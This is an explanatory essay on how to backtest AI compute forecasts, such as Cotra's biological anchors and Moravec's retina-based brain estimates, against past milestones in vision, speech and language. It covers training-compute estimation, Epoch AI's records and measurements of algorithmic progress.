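# Backtesting AI compute forecasts against past milestones in vision, speech and language

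## How a compute forecast can be tested against past milestones

A compute forecast estimates how much computation a machine will need to do some task as well as people do. The most ambitious forecasts concern a machine that could replace a person at almost any work, and nobody can check them directly until such a machine is built. But computers have already reached what researchers called human level on many narrower tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph, transcribing a telephone conversation, and answering questions about a paragraph of text. Many of those systems are documented well enough to work out how much computation they took.

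A backtest uses that record by applying a forecasting method to a past milestone and comparing the output with what happened. A postdiction is a model's output for an event that happened before the model was built. If a method's postdictions are poor, there is less reason to believe its forecasts.

### Computation and its units

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP measures a total amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures a rate, the number of operations per second. Estimates for the brain are usually rates, but the computation used to train a machine is a total, so comparing them requires multiplying the rate by a length of time.

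A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the network examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Training compute is the total FLOP used in this process. Inference compute is the amount needed to run the finished network, per second or per task. In a simple network, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per pass, so a network with a billion parameters uses about two billion FLOP on one input. Training repeats that work over millions or billions of inputs and uses additional FLOP to adjust the parameters.

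An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10²³ and 10²⁶ differ by three orders of magnitude. People measure compute forecast errors in orders of magnitude because the forecasts are so uncertain that a factor of two hardly matters.

### Requirement and date

The compute requirement for a capability is the least training compute that would reach it with the methods of a given year. Forecasting when the capability will arrive requires further assumptions. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, treated the requirement and the date separately. Cotra asked how many FLOP it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train "transformative AI", meaning a model whose copies would together change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

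To turn the compute estimate into a year, Cotra needed three more forecasts, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing. Better algorithms would halve the necessary compute every two to three years, the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the resulting probability of transformative AI as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

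A forecaster can estimate the compute needed for a milestone correctly and still get its date wrong, or get the date right because two errors cancelled. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's big error was in algorithmic progress, which she assumed would be 30% a year but was about 200%. A backtest against milestones tests the compute estimate, meaning how many FLOP a given ability needed with the methods of that year.

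### The steps of a backtest

1. Fix the forecast and its date. Write down the number or formula as the forecaster published it, and the year whose methods it presumes. If somebody has retouched the formula since the milestone, the comparison proves little.
2. Derive what the forecast implies for a narrower task. An estimate for a whole mind contains no figure for recognising faces, so the tester needs a rule for cutting it down, such as the share of the brain that does the job. Forecasters seldom supply the rule, and a good deal of the argument about any backtest is really about this step.
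3. Choose a threshold: the score or ability at which the milestone counts as reached. It is best to choose it before looking at the compute figures.
4. Find the training compute of the systems that reached the threshold, and take the smallest.
5. Compute log₁₀(forecast ÷ observed). The result is the error in orders of magnitude.

A positive result means the forecast was too high, because machines reached the milestone with less compute than predicted. A negative result means it was too low, and zero means it was correct.

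In an invented example, a forecaster in 2010 estimates that training a machine equal to an adult human would take 10²⁷ FLOP, and that telling birds apart by sight occupies a thousandth of an adult brain. If compute is proportional to the share of the brain used, bird recognition should require 10²⁴ FLOP. The tester sets the threshold at 95% correct on a fixed set of photographs, the score achieved by a panel of experienced birdwatchers. In 2016 two networks pass 95%, one trained with 10²² FLOP and the other with 10²¹. Using the smaller figure, log₁₀(10²⁴ ÷ 10²¹) = 3, so the forecast was too high by a factor of a thousand. Some of that gap may come from six years of better algorithms, which a careful tester would correct for. The result also depends on the threshold. If the tester had required 99%, which no network reached until one used 10²⁵ FLOP, the result would be −1, meaning the forecast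 was too low by a factor of ten.

Past milestones can show that a forecast was too high more conclusively than they can show it was too low. If a network passed the threshold with 10²¹ FLOP, then 10²¹ was enough, and a forecast of 10²⁴ for the same methods was too high by at least three orders of magnitude, since a more efficient team might have needed even less. If the forecast was 10²⁰ and the first success took 10²¹, the forecast may have been too low, or the builders may have used more compute than they needed. Stronger evidence that a forecast was too low would come from serious attempts that used the forecast amount and failed.

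The forecaster's stated uncertainty also matters. Cotra published probability distributions, some of them many orders of magnitude wide. If a forecast said the answer might lie five orders of magnitude from the median, a miss of two orders is little evidence against it.

### The exchange of 2022

The proposal to test Cotra's method this way came up in a comment thread. A 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument over AI forecasts takes place, asked people who quote a date for transformative AI to say whose reasoning they were relying on. One of the sample answers in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* was that the speaker had put their own numbers into the "bio anchors framework", the usual short name for Cotra's method.

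Jacob Cannell replied that he was surprised people took the framework so seriously, since in Cannell's view it was not a simple model that accounts for past results. Cannell wrote that applying any of its main anchors to the arrival of networks that match primate vision or the language areas of the cortex gives an estimate orders of magnitude above the compute those networks used. Cannell had spent a couple of days gathering data for a simpler model and now relied on that instead.

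A reply, apparently from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, called this unfair, saying that biological anchors was by many legible metrics the best publicly available model and fit the past reasonably well. But the replier also thought Cotra's compute estimates were orders of magnitude too high, found the claim about vision and hearing plausible, wanted Cannell to elaborate on it, and was curious what Cotra would say. Cannell and the replier therefore agreed that the estimated compute requirement was too high, but they disagreed about whether the past already showed this, and the calculation that might have settled the question was missing.

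Part of the disagreement was over the word "Bayesian". Cannell used it strictly, for a model that multiplies a prior, which penalises complexity, by a likelihood, which measures how well the hypothesis fits the evidence. Cannell seems right that Cotra's report computed no explicit likelihood over past systems, but its method could still fit the past well. Cannell conceded that a proper comparison would require studying biological anchors more closely than Cannell had yet done.

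### How biological anchors works

Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong on 18 September 2020, warning that the estimates were "very much in flux". Cotra treats the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, then asks how much computation went into making a brain. That question has several reasonable answers, and Cotra worked out six, called "anchors".

Three of the six, the neural-network anchors, share a formula:

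Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much experience as a person does in one second. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and assumed a model would need ten times as much, 10¹⁶, reasoning that engineers' designs are somewhat worse than nature's.

P is the number of parameters. Typical networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass, and Cotra assumed that a model working at human speed would make 0.1 to 10 passes per second. From the resulting range, Cotra chose about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

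A model with P parameters must learn from K × P^α data points. This expression comes from a learning curve, a formula fitted to existing networks. The exponent α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs roughly six times the data.

H is the horizon length, the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to determine whether one of the model's attempts succeeded. It may be a second or so for guessing the next word and could be years for running a company. The model has to run for the whole horizon to yield one data point, so total training compute is proportional to H. Cotra allowed H to range from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years) and named it the biggest source of uncertainty.

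The argument for long horizons draws on evolution. A transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Natural selection shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years, so it might take about that long to tell which of two models learns better. The counterarguments are that trainers can reward behaviour that usually leads to later success without waiting for the outcome, that long tasks can often be broken into short ones, and that skills learned over minutes may carry over to tasks that take days. Cotra's example is OpenAI's program for the video game Dota. A game takes about 20 minutes, but the program learned to beat people with a horizon of about two minutes, mainly because it was superb at close combat, though only decent at strategy. Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers found horizon length the most contentious part of the analysis.

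Of the other three anchors, only the genome anchor uses the formula. It sets P at 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome, with horizons of one year or more. Under the lifetime anchor, training takes as much computation as a brain performs while a child grows up, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra then raised that by about three orders of magnitude, partly because existing systems already needed far more experience than a person gets in one life. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had some 10,000 lifetimes of it. Under the evolution anchor, training takes as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds by an average population of 10²¹ creatures, each with a nervous system like a small worm's at 10⁴ FLOP/s, to get 10⁴¹ FLOP.

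| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | H from 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | H from 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | H from 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁸ | 15% |
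| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. (For the long horizon Cotra's text prints a lower bound of 8.8 hours, apparently a slip, since the stated median of one year only fits a million seconds.)

These medians are less precise than they look. With central values for the short horizon, including H at 32 seconds and K at the 1,700 that Cotra uses elsewhere, the formula gives about 2 × 10³². Cotra gives 10³¹, and Epoch AI gives 10³². The discrepancy is not necessarily a mistake, because medians taken over whole distributions need not equal the product of the central values. But a backtest that finds this anchor off by a single order of magnitude is only weak evidence against it.

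The upward adjustment to the lifetime anchor is also disputable. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) argues that this adjustment counts the inefficiency of machines twice, because that inefficiency is already included in the estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which translates neurons into machine arithmetic. The essay assumes a learning algorithm quite unlike today's networks, one that would need no more experience than a brain does. For ordinary networks, the need for more data is still a good reason to adjust. A tester has to decide whether to start from 10²⁴ FLOP or the adjusted figure, and that choice alone changes the result by three orders of magnitude or more.

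### Cutting the method down to a single task

Cotra applied the formula to one narrow task, learning an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. Cotra set the horizon at an hour, or 3,600 seconds, and guessed that the task needs a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The learning curve then gives 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ data points, for a total of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (The printed calculation uses 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, but only 3 × 10⁹ gives Cotra's answer.) At the assumed price, the training would have cost $200 million, so Cotra was not surprised that nobody had done it.

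With the genome anchor, the same task needs one data point for each of 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters. That takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and costs less than $3 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build networks that learn this way, and Cotra counted that against the genome anchor.

This is a small backtest that uses a failure instead of a success. Cotra also noted that the framework implied the networks of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which did not look obviously false. The replier in 2022 therefore had some evidence to cite. But both checks depend on loose judgements about what counts as mouse-like or bee-like ability, and neither compares a forecast with the measured compute of a system that passed a human threshold, which is the comparison needed to address Cannell's examples.

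Anyone who does that for vision or language runs into three features of the method.

In the neural-network anchors, the training compute forecast falls more than proportionally as the task shrinks. A brain region that does a tenth of the computation gets a tenth of F and a tenth of the parameters, and fewer parameters need less data, so the forecast falls by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63. In the lifetime anchor it falls by a factor of ten. A tester who multiplies Cotra's total by the share of the brain devoted to vision will therefore get too high a forecast from the neural-network anchors and make the method look worse than it is.

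One of Cotra's corrections does not transfer to past milestones, so the tester should remove it. Cotra ruled out any requirement below 10²³ FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10²⁷, because a company would presumably have built transformative AI already if it took so little compute. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. The correction makes sense for transformative AI, but not for recognising photographs, which networks had learned to do with far less compute.

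An image classifier gets immediate feedback on each label, so its horizon length, H, is a second or less. Its success or failure helps test Cotra's estimates of brain computation, model size and data requirements, but provides very little evidence about whether H should be a minute or a year. The choice of H accounts for seven orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and long-horizon medians.

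### Forecasts from brains and forecasts from learning curves

Biological anchors belongs to a family of forecasts that start from the brain. The forecaster estimates how much computation some piece of nervous tissue performs, scales it up or down to the task, and assumes that a machine will need a similar amount, with some allowance for less efficient engineering. The main appeal of this method is that it can produce a forecast long before any machine comes near the task. The forecast can be wrong because of the estimate for the tissue, the share of the brain assigned to the task, or the assumption that machines and brains are about equally efficient, and a single backtest will not usually show which.

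The other family of forecasts extrapolates learning curves. The forecaster trains a series of networks, fits a formula relating their error to their data, size or compute, and extends the curve until the error falls to the human level. This requires no estimate of the brain, so the backtest is cleaner. The tester fits the curve to the runs that existed at the time, finds the compute at which it crosses the human error rate, and compares that with the compute used by the run that actually crossed it. The method can fail if the trend changes outside the range of the data or researchers change methods partway, and it requires measuring human error in the same units as the networks' error. Cotra's neural-network anchors combine both families, taking model size from the brain and data requirements from a learning curve, so a bad result could come from either part.

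## The records a backtest needs

A tester needs a dated forecast with its assumptions, benchmark scores over time, a human baseline, and the training compute of the systems tested. The first three are usually published, but the tester often has to estimate the training compute and then adjust it for the years between the forecast and the milestone.

### Forecasts, scores and human baselines

Cotra's forecast is a good one to test because it has a publication date, an explicit formula and a stated year for its algorithms. If a forecast gives only a quantity of computation, that quantity could mean the amount needed with the methods available when the forecast was made, or with those available when the machine arrives. The tester has to choose one of these meanings before deciding whether to adjust for better algorithms.

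Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Hernandez and Brown (2020), reports that machines took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), seven years on ImageNet (a large set of labelled photographs) and nine months on GLUE (a collection of language tests). Once every new model gets nearly everything right, developers have little reason to keep running the test, so fewer results are recorded for smaller models that could also pass it.

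One repair is to put many benchmarks on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A tester can use the formula to estimate how a model would have done on a test it never took, but the estimate relies on one number to represent every ability. Several Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that involves images, so a single scale is least reliable for narrow abilities like vision. Epoch AI, which maintains an updated version of the scale, moved it to a Bayesian model in November 2026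 to get better-founded error estimates.

A human baseline depends on how many people took the test, how much they had practised and how much time they were given. Researchers dispute several of the best-known baselines, so the record should include these conditions along with the score.

### Estimating training compute

Some developers report their training compute. For the rest, there are two ways to estimate it. The first is to count operations:

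Training FLOP = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × examples × epochs

A forward pass runs the network once on one example. The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-add is two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the whole training step takes about three times as much as the forward pass alone. An epoch is one run through the training data. For the usual kind of language model, the formula reduces to 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the words and word fragments the model reads in training.

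The second way starts from the hardware:

Training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is below 100% because the chip spends part of the time waiting for data. In large training runs it is typically 30 to 50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills in its database.

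AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, is a convenient example because its developers published enough for both methods. The figures come from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*:

- Counting: 0.75 × 10⁹ multiply-adds × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ images × 90 epochs ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
- Hardware: 2 chips × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

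OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ for the first estimate, presumably because it used unrounded inputs. The two estimates agree more closely than the method can guarantee, because the second assumes a utilisation of 0.33. A utilisation of 0.2 would have given 3.0 × 10¹⁷, and 0.5 would have given 7.5 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three for systems since 2012, and within an order of magnitude for older ones.

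Other systems documented in enough detail to use both methods show gaps of about that size or smaller. For the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2, the counting method gives 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the hardware method gives 2.1 × 10¹⁹. For Meta's language model Llama 2-70B, Epoch AI's *Records* lists 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by counting and 7.7 × 10²³ by hardware.

The larger errors come from missing facts. OpenAI had hardware details for one neural translation system, but the production version had used 100 to 1,000 times more data, in one epoch instead of about ten. That implies 10 to 100 times more compute, so OpenAI multiplied its estimate by about 32, the geometric mean of that range. Counting conventions can also cause errors, because some developers count a multiply-add as one operation instead of two, which halves the total. These estimates cover only the run that produced the finished model, not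 the trial runs the developers learned from while building it.

### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's collection of training compute estimates is the largest public one and covers models from 1950 onwards. In late November 2026 it held 3,731 models, but it had training compute for only 1,429 (38%). It had the number of chips for 23%, the training time for 15%, and the utilisation for 63 models, so nearly every estimate based on hardware depends on a guess about utilisation.

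Each record has a confidence label that stands for a 90% interval around the compute estimate. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is labelled Speculative because Epoch AI had only second-hand reports of its training run. A tester can apply these intervals to the backtest result. If the compute estimate is Speculative, for example, an error of one order of magnitude is not evidence against the forecast.

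The database has the fewest models from the earlier years, which a backtest needs most. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, in June 2026 it had 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onwards, but only 131 and 152 from 2010 to 2018, and 215 models of all kinds from before 2010. Epoch AI expects coverage of specialised fields such as audio to be even thinner. Much of the shortage arises because the original papers left out the information. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) reviewed 1,058 papers for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* and found that many gave no details of computation, and that too few speech papers gave them to allow an analysis.

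When a developer releases one model in several sizes, Epoch AI's database preferentially includes the version that used the most compute. A backtest needs the smallest version that passed the threshold, so the tester has to check the paper for smaller versions.

Some entries would also make a backtest circular, because their compute was estimated from benchmark scores. Epoch AI sometimes does this for models with almost no published details, using a curve fitted to the scores and compute of better-documented models. It tells users to exclude these entries from any study of how compute relates to benchmarks, which would include a backtest.

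### First successes, failures and milestones not yet reached

The compute used by the first system to pass a milestone can be a loose upper bound on the compute required, because its builders weren't trying to minimize it. When Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet, it reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, so almost a third of the run added very little accuracy. They also shrank a later classifier, ResNet-50, to a size better suited to AlexNet's level of accuracy, which cut the compute by a factor of 2.1. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule often cut the compute needed to reach that level by a further factor of two to four.

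Waste of this kind multiplies the compute used by a factor of several, perhaps ten. A published learning curve of accuracy against compute would let the tester correct for part of it by showing where the run crossed the threshold. But the curve would not show how much compute a better idea, available that year but overlooked, would have saved.

Failures give only weak lower bounds on the compute a milestone needs. A network that used 10²⁰ FLOP and missed the threshold shows only that one design, with one set of data and settings, needed more. For example, researchers long thought that SGD, a simple rule for adjusting parameters, was inherently worse than another rule, Adam, for training transformers, the network design behind most language models since 2017. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found it nearly impossible to scale up a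 transformer with SGD and large batches of examples, but they cite another team that found settings under which SGD did almost as well as Adam. A lower bound deserves weight when several capable teams have all failed at about the same compute.

Testing only the milestones that machines have reached creates a worse bias. Suppose a forecaster estimates that nine tasks need 10²² FLOP each, and the true requirements are 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and so on up to 10²⁶. The errors, measured in orders of magnitude, average zero. But if the largest training run so far used 10²² FLOP, machines can have reached only the five easiest milestones, where the errors are +4, +3, +2, +1 and 0. These average +2, so a tester who looks only at those five will conclude that the forecast was too high by a factor of 100.

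Keeping the other four tasks in the test and recording each as "more than the largest serious attempt" corrects the bias. The bias also shrinks as training runs grow. Once someone has used 10²⁶ FLOP on each task, all nine count and the average error is zero.

A tester can choose only from tasks that somebody has measured. Hernandez and Brown cite a warning from the researcher Katja Grace that progress is probably faster on problems with good measures, and that people are more likely to notice problems where progress is fast.

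### Correcting for algorithmic progress

To correct for better algorithms, suppose the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of g each year, and the milestone came t years after the forecast. Then

requirement at the forecast date ≈ observed compute × g^t

For the invented bird-recognition example, with its 2010 forecast of 10²⁴ FLOP and a 2016 network that used 10²¹, the result depends heavily on g:

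| | g = 1.7 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| g⁶ | 24 | 729 |
| Requirement with 2010 methods | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP | 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Error, in orders of magnitude | +1.6 | +0.1 |

The forecast was too high by a factor of about 40 with g at 1.7 and nearly perfect with g at 3. The gap between the two corrections widens the further ahead a forecast was made. At twenty years, they are 4 × 10⁴ and 3.5 × 10⁹, a difference of five orders of magnitude. So for old forecasts, the choice of g can matter more than any error in the compute estimate.

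### Measurements of g

Hernandez and Brown took the most direct approach, retraining popular image classifiers and stopping each one when it matched AlexNet's score of 79.1% on ImageNet, where an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five guesses. AlexNet needed 44 times as much compute to reach that score as EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019. The compute needed therefore halved every 16 months, which gives a g of about 1.7. Cotra relied mainly on this result in estimating algorithmic progress. The result depends somewhat on when AlexNet's developers stopped training, since stopping after 62 epochs instead of 90 would have made the gain 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also found faster progress on other tasks, including a 61-fold gain in three years in machine translation, or a g of almost 4.

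In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used the published results of ImageNet classifiers, without retraining any, to fit a formula relating accuracy to compute, data and year. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halves every nine months, which makes g about 2.5. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, which puts g between 1.4 and 8.

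They also showed that Hernandez and Brown's measure of progress depends heavily on the accuracy threshold. The compute required halved every 7.7 months at a threshold of 60% accuracy on the first guess, but every 0.67 months at 88%. The second figure would mean the requirement falls more than 200,000-fold each year, which is not a credible rate of invention. Early designs might need almost unlimited compute to reach 88%, so any later network that reaches it appears to save an enormous amount of compute.

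There is also a cruder estimate for ImageNet. Thompson and colleagues added a time trend to their analysis of compute and accuracy, and found that three years of better algorithms improved accuracy about as much as a tenfold increase in compute, which gives a g of about 2.2.

For language, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses results from 2012 to 2023 for 231 models on three standard collections of text. It starts from a learning curve in which a model's error falls as its parameters and data increase, and lets the effective value of both grow by a fixed percentage each year. In its preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so g is about 2.7.

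Ho and colleagues' trend implies a gain of about 22,000 times from 2014 to 2023, but they warn that they saw no gain that large in their data. The newer models also used more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger runs statistically. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a later analysis by Whitfill (2025) suggests that correcting for this could cut the total by about a factor of ten.

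Gundlach and colleagues then looked for the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same error. Going all the way back to an LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time, multiplied the compute needed by 7.9. Even after they added published estimates for the improvements they could not test, the total gain was less than a hundredfold.

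Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at an easy error threshold and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the larger runs of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, and got 352-fold for the switch to transformers, a further 3.7-fold for a better balance between parameters and data, and 3,360-fold in total. That makes g about 2.1 for the largest models. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole gain since 2012 may be only 20-fold, which makes g about 1.3. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. Still, a survey in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also suggests that scale matters, since it found that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

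If that is right, g depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. A series of growing transformers with one further improvement gains 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but nothing after the first step when measured against ordinary transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a single better algorithm's advantage over an old one grows with compute, and observers mistake this for a stream of new inventions. A backtest should compare against the best methods of the forecast year, which means something like an LSTM for a forecast from 2012 and a transformer for one from 2020. For the 2020 forecast, the correction should leave out the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers.

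*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reading of the same results. Researchers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because those were the runs they had. If compute had stopped growing, they might have worked on small runs instead. The low g at small scale would then partly reflect what people chose to work on.

Studies of recent models mostly give higher numbers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of running openly available models at a fixed benchmark score, adjusts for falling hardware prices, and estimates a factor of about 3 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with the estimate from Ho and colleagues and a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The three figures are close, but the first concerns the cost of running models, the second concerns the compute for training them, and the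 third is a guess, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The outlier is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It tracks how the least training compute used to reach each capability level falls over time. The estimate depends on subjective weights for the different levels and leaves out proprietary models whose compute is unknown. A commenter on the essay argues that this omission probably makes the estimate too low and gives rates of 16× to 26× a year for some levels.

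Over the six years of the bird example, these estimates give very different corrections:

| Source | What it measures | g | g⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Language, at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.3 | 5 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, at AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 | 24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large scale | Language, at 10²² FLOP | 2.1 | 86 |
| Thompson and colleagues | Images, time trend | 2.2 | 100 |
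| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images, statistical fit | 2.5 | 260 |
| Ho and colleagues | Language, statistical fit | 2.7 | 380 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3 | 730 |
| MIRI | Least compute at each capability level | 60 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |

Most of these estimates fall between 1.7 and 3, so a verdict that holds at both values is fairly safe. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the annual fall at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to an order of magnitude. It also suggests that much of the gain may come from better training data rather than algorithms. This makes little difference to the correction, as long as the forecaster was assuming the data of the day as well as its methods.

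The correction may also be too small for another reason. Most of these measurements track progress after a machine has first reached a capability, but the backtest needs the rate of progress in the years before. Hernandez and Brown suspect that progress is often faster in those years, because the first success tends to come from an idea that makes an impractical task practical. Their example is Go, where scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing network, could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that reached top level. A tester who applies a later, slower g to the earlier years will underestimate the compute the old methods needed, and will be too quick to judge the forecast too high.

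## Moravec's forecasts from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began estimating the brain's computing power almost fifty years before Cotra did. In the early 1970s he was a student at Stanford, trying to make a computer see. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought the computers were about a million times too slow. They ran at about 1 MIPS, or a million instructions per second, and his first estimate for the brain was 10¹² operations per second. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he got this figure by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. In the 1980s he replaced it with a calculation based on the retina.

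### From the retina to the brain

The retina is the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it better than almost any other part of the nervous system, and roboticists had written programs that do some of the same work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation:

- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports edges or motion in its own small patch of the image.
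- Each fibre reports about ten times a second, which makes 10⁷ detections per second.
- A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.

Multiplying these gives 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, for the retina.

Moravec then scaled up from the retina to the whole brain. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations per second. In 1998 he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so his estimate rose to 10¹⁴. His 1999 magazine article *Rise of the Robots* scaled by weight, with a ratio of 75,000, and rounded to the same figure.

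This is the weakest step. The 1998 paper lists 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of 1,000, which would make the estimate 10¹². The 1988 figure must have been based on different counts. The same retina calculation can therefore give anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁴, depending on which neuron counts the forecaster uses and whether they treat neurons or volume as the better measure of computation.

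The estimate also assumes efficient programs that do the job of whole groups of neurons. Simulating every neuron would take more, possibly much more, computation. A more abstract program might take less, as Moravec concedes in *ripples and puddles*, but finding one might be superhumanly difficult.

Moravec used chess to check his 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to a computer running about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and one three-hundredth might have seemed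 just as plausible if Deep Blue had been ten times slower.

The history of the field is better evidence that computing power matters, though it doesn't support any particular estimate of the brain's computing power. From 1960 to 1990 most AI researchers worked with about 1 MIPS, and progress was slow. Chess programmers had access to much larger machines, and their programs kept improving. In vision, a program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS, a patch of grey with 10 and a road with 100.

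### What Moravec forecast in 1988

Later writers disagree about when *Mind Children* predicted human-level AI would arrive. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of brain-based forecasts, has an imaginary Moravec predict it for "2010 or thereabouts" in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, gives 2010 to 2020 in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), and others say 2028.

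The book projects that if prices kept falling at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. It puts human equivalence forty years away, in 2028. Its opening line, which Kirkus Reviews quoted at the time, says robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years, or by 2038.

So 2010 was the date for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer, and 2028 is the better date for the forecast of humanlike machines. This is consistent with Moravec's own summary in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, where he gives the forecast as humanlike performance in $10,000 personal computers in forty years. The book's price was $1,000, but at the rate prices were falling, the difference changes the date by only a few years. In the 1998 paper, Moravec explains that he didn't expect anyone to use a supercomputer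 because nobody would devote a $20 million machine to imitating one person when millions of people were available.

| Forecast made | Brain estimate, operations per second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 10¹² | Crash programme costing billions of dollars | Within about ten years |
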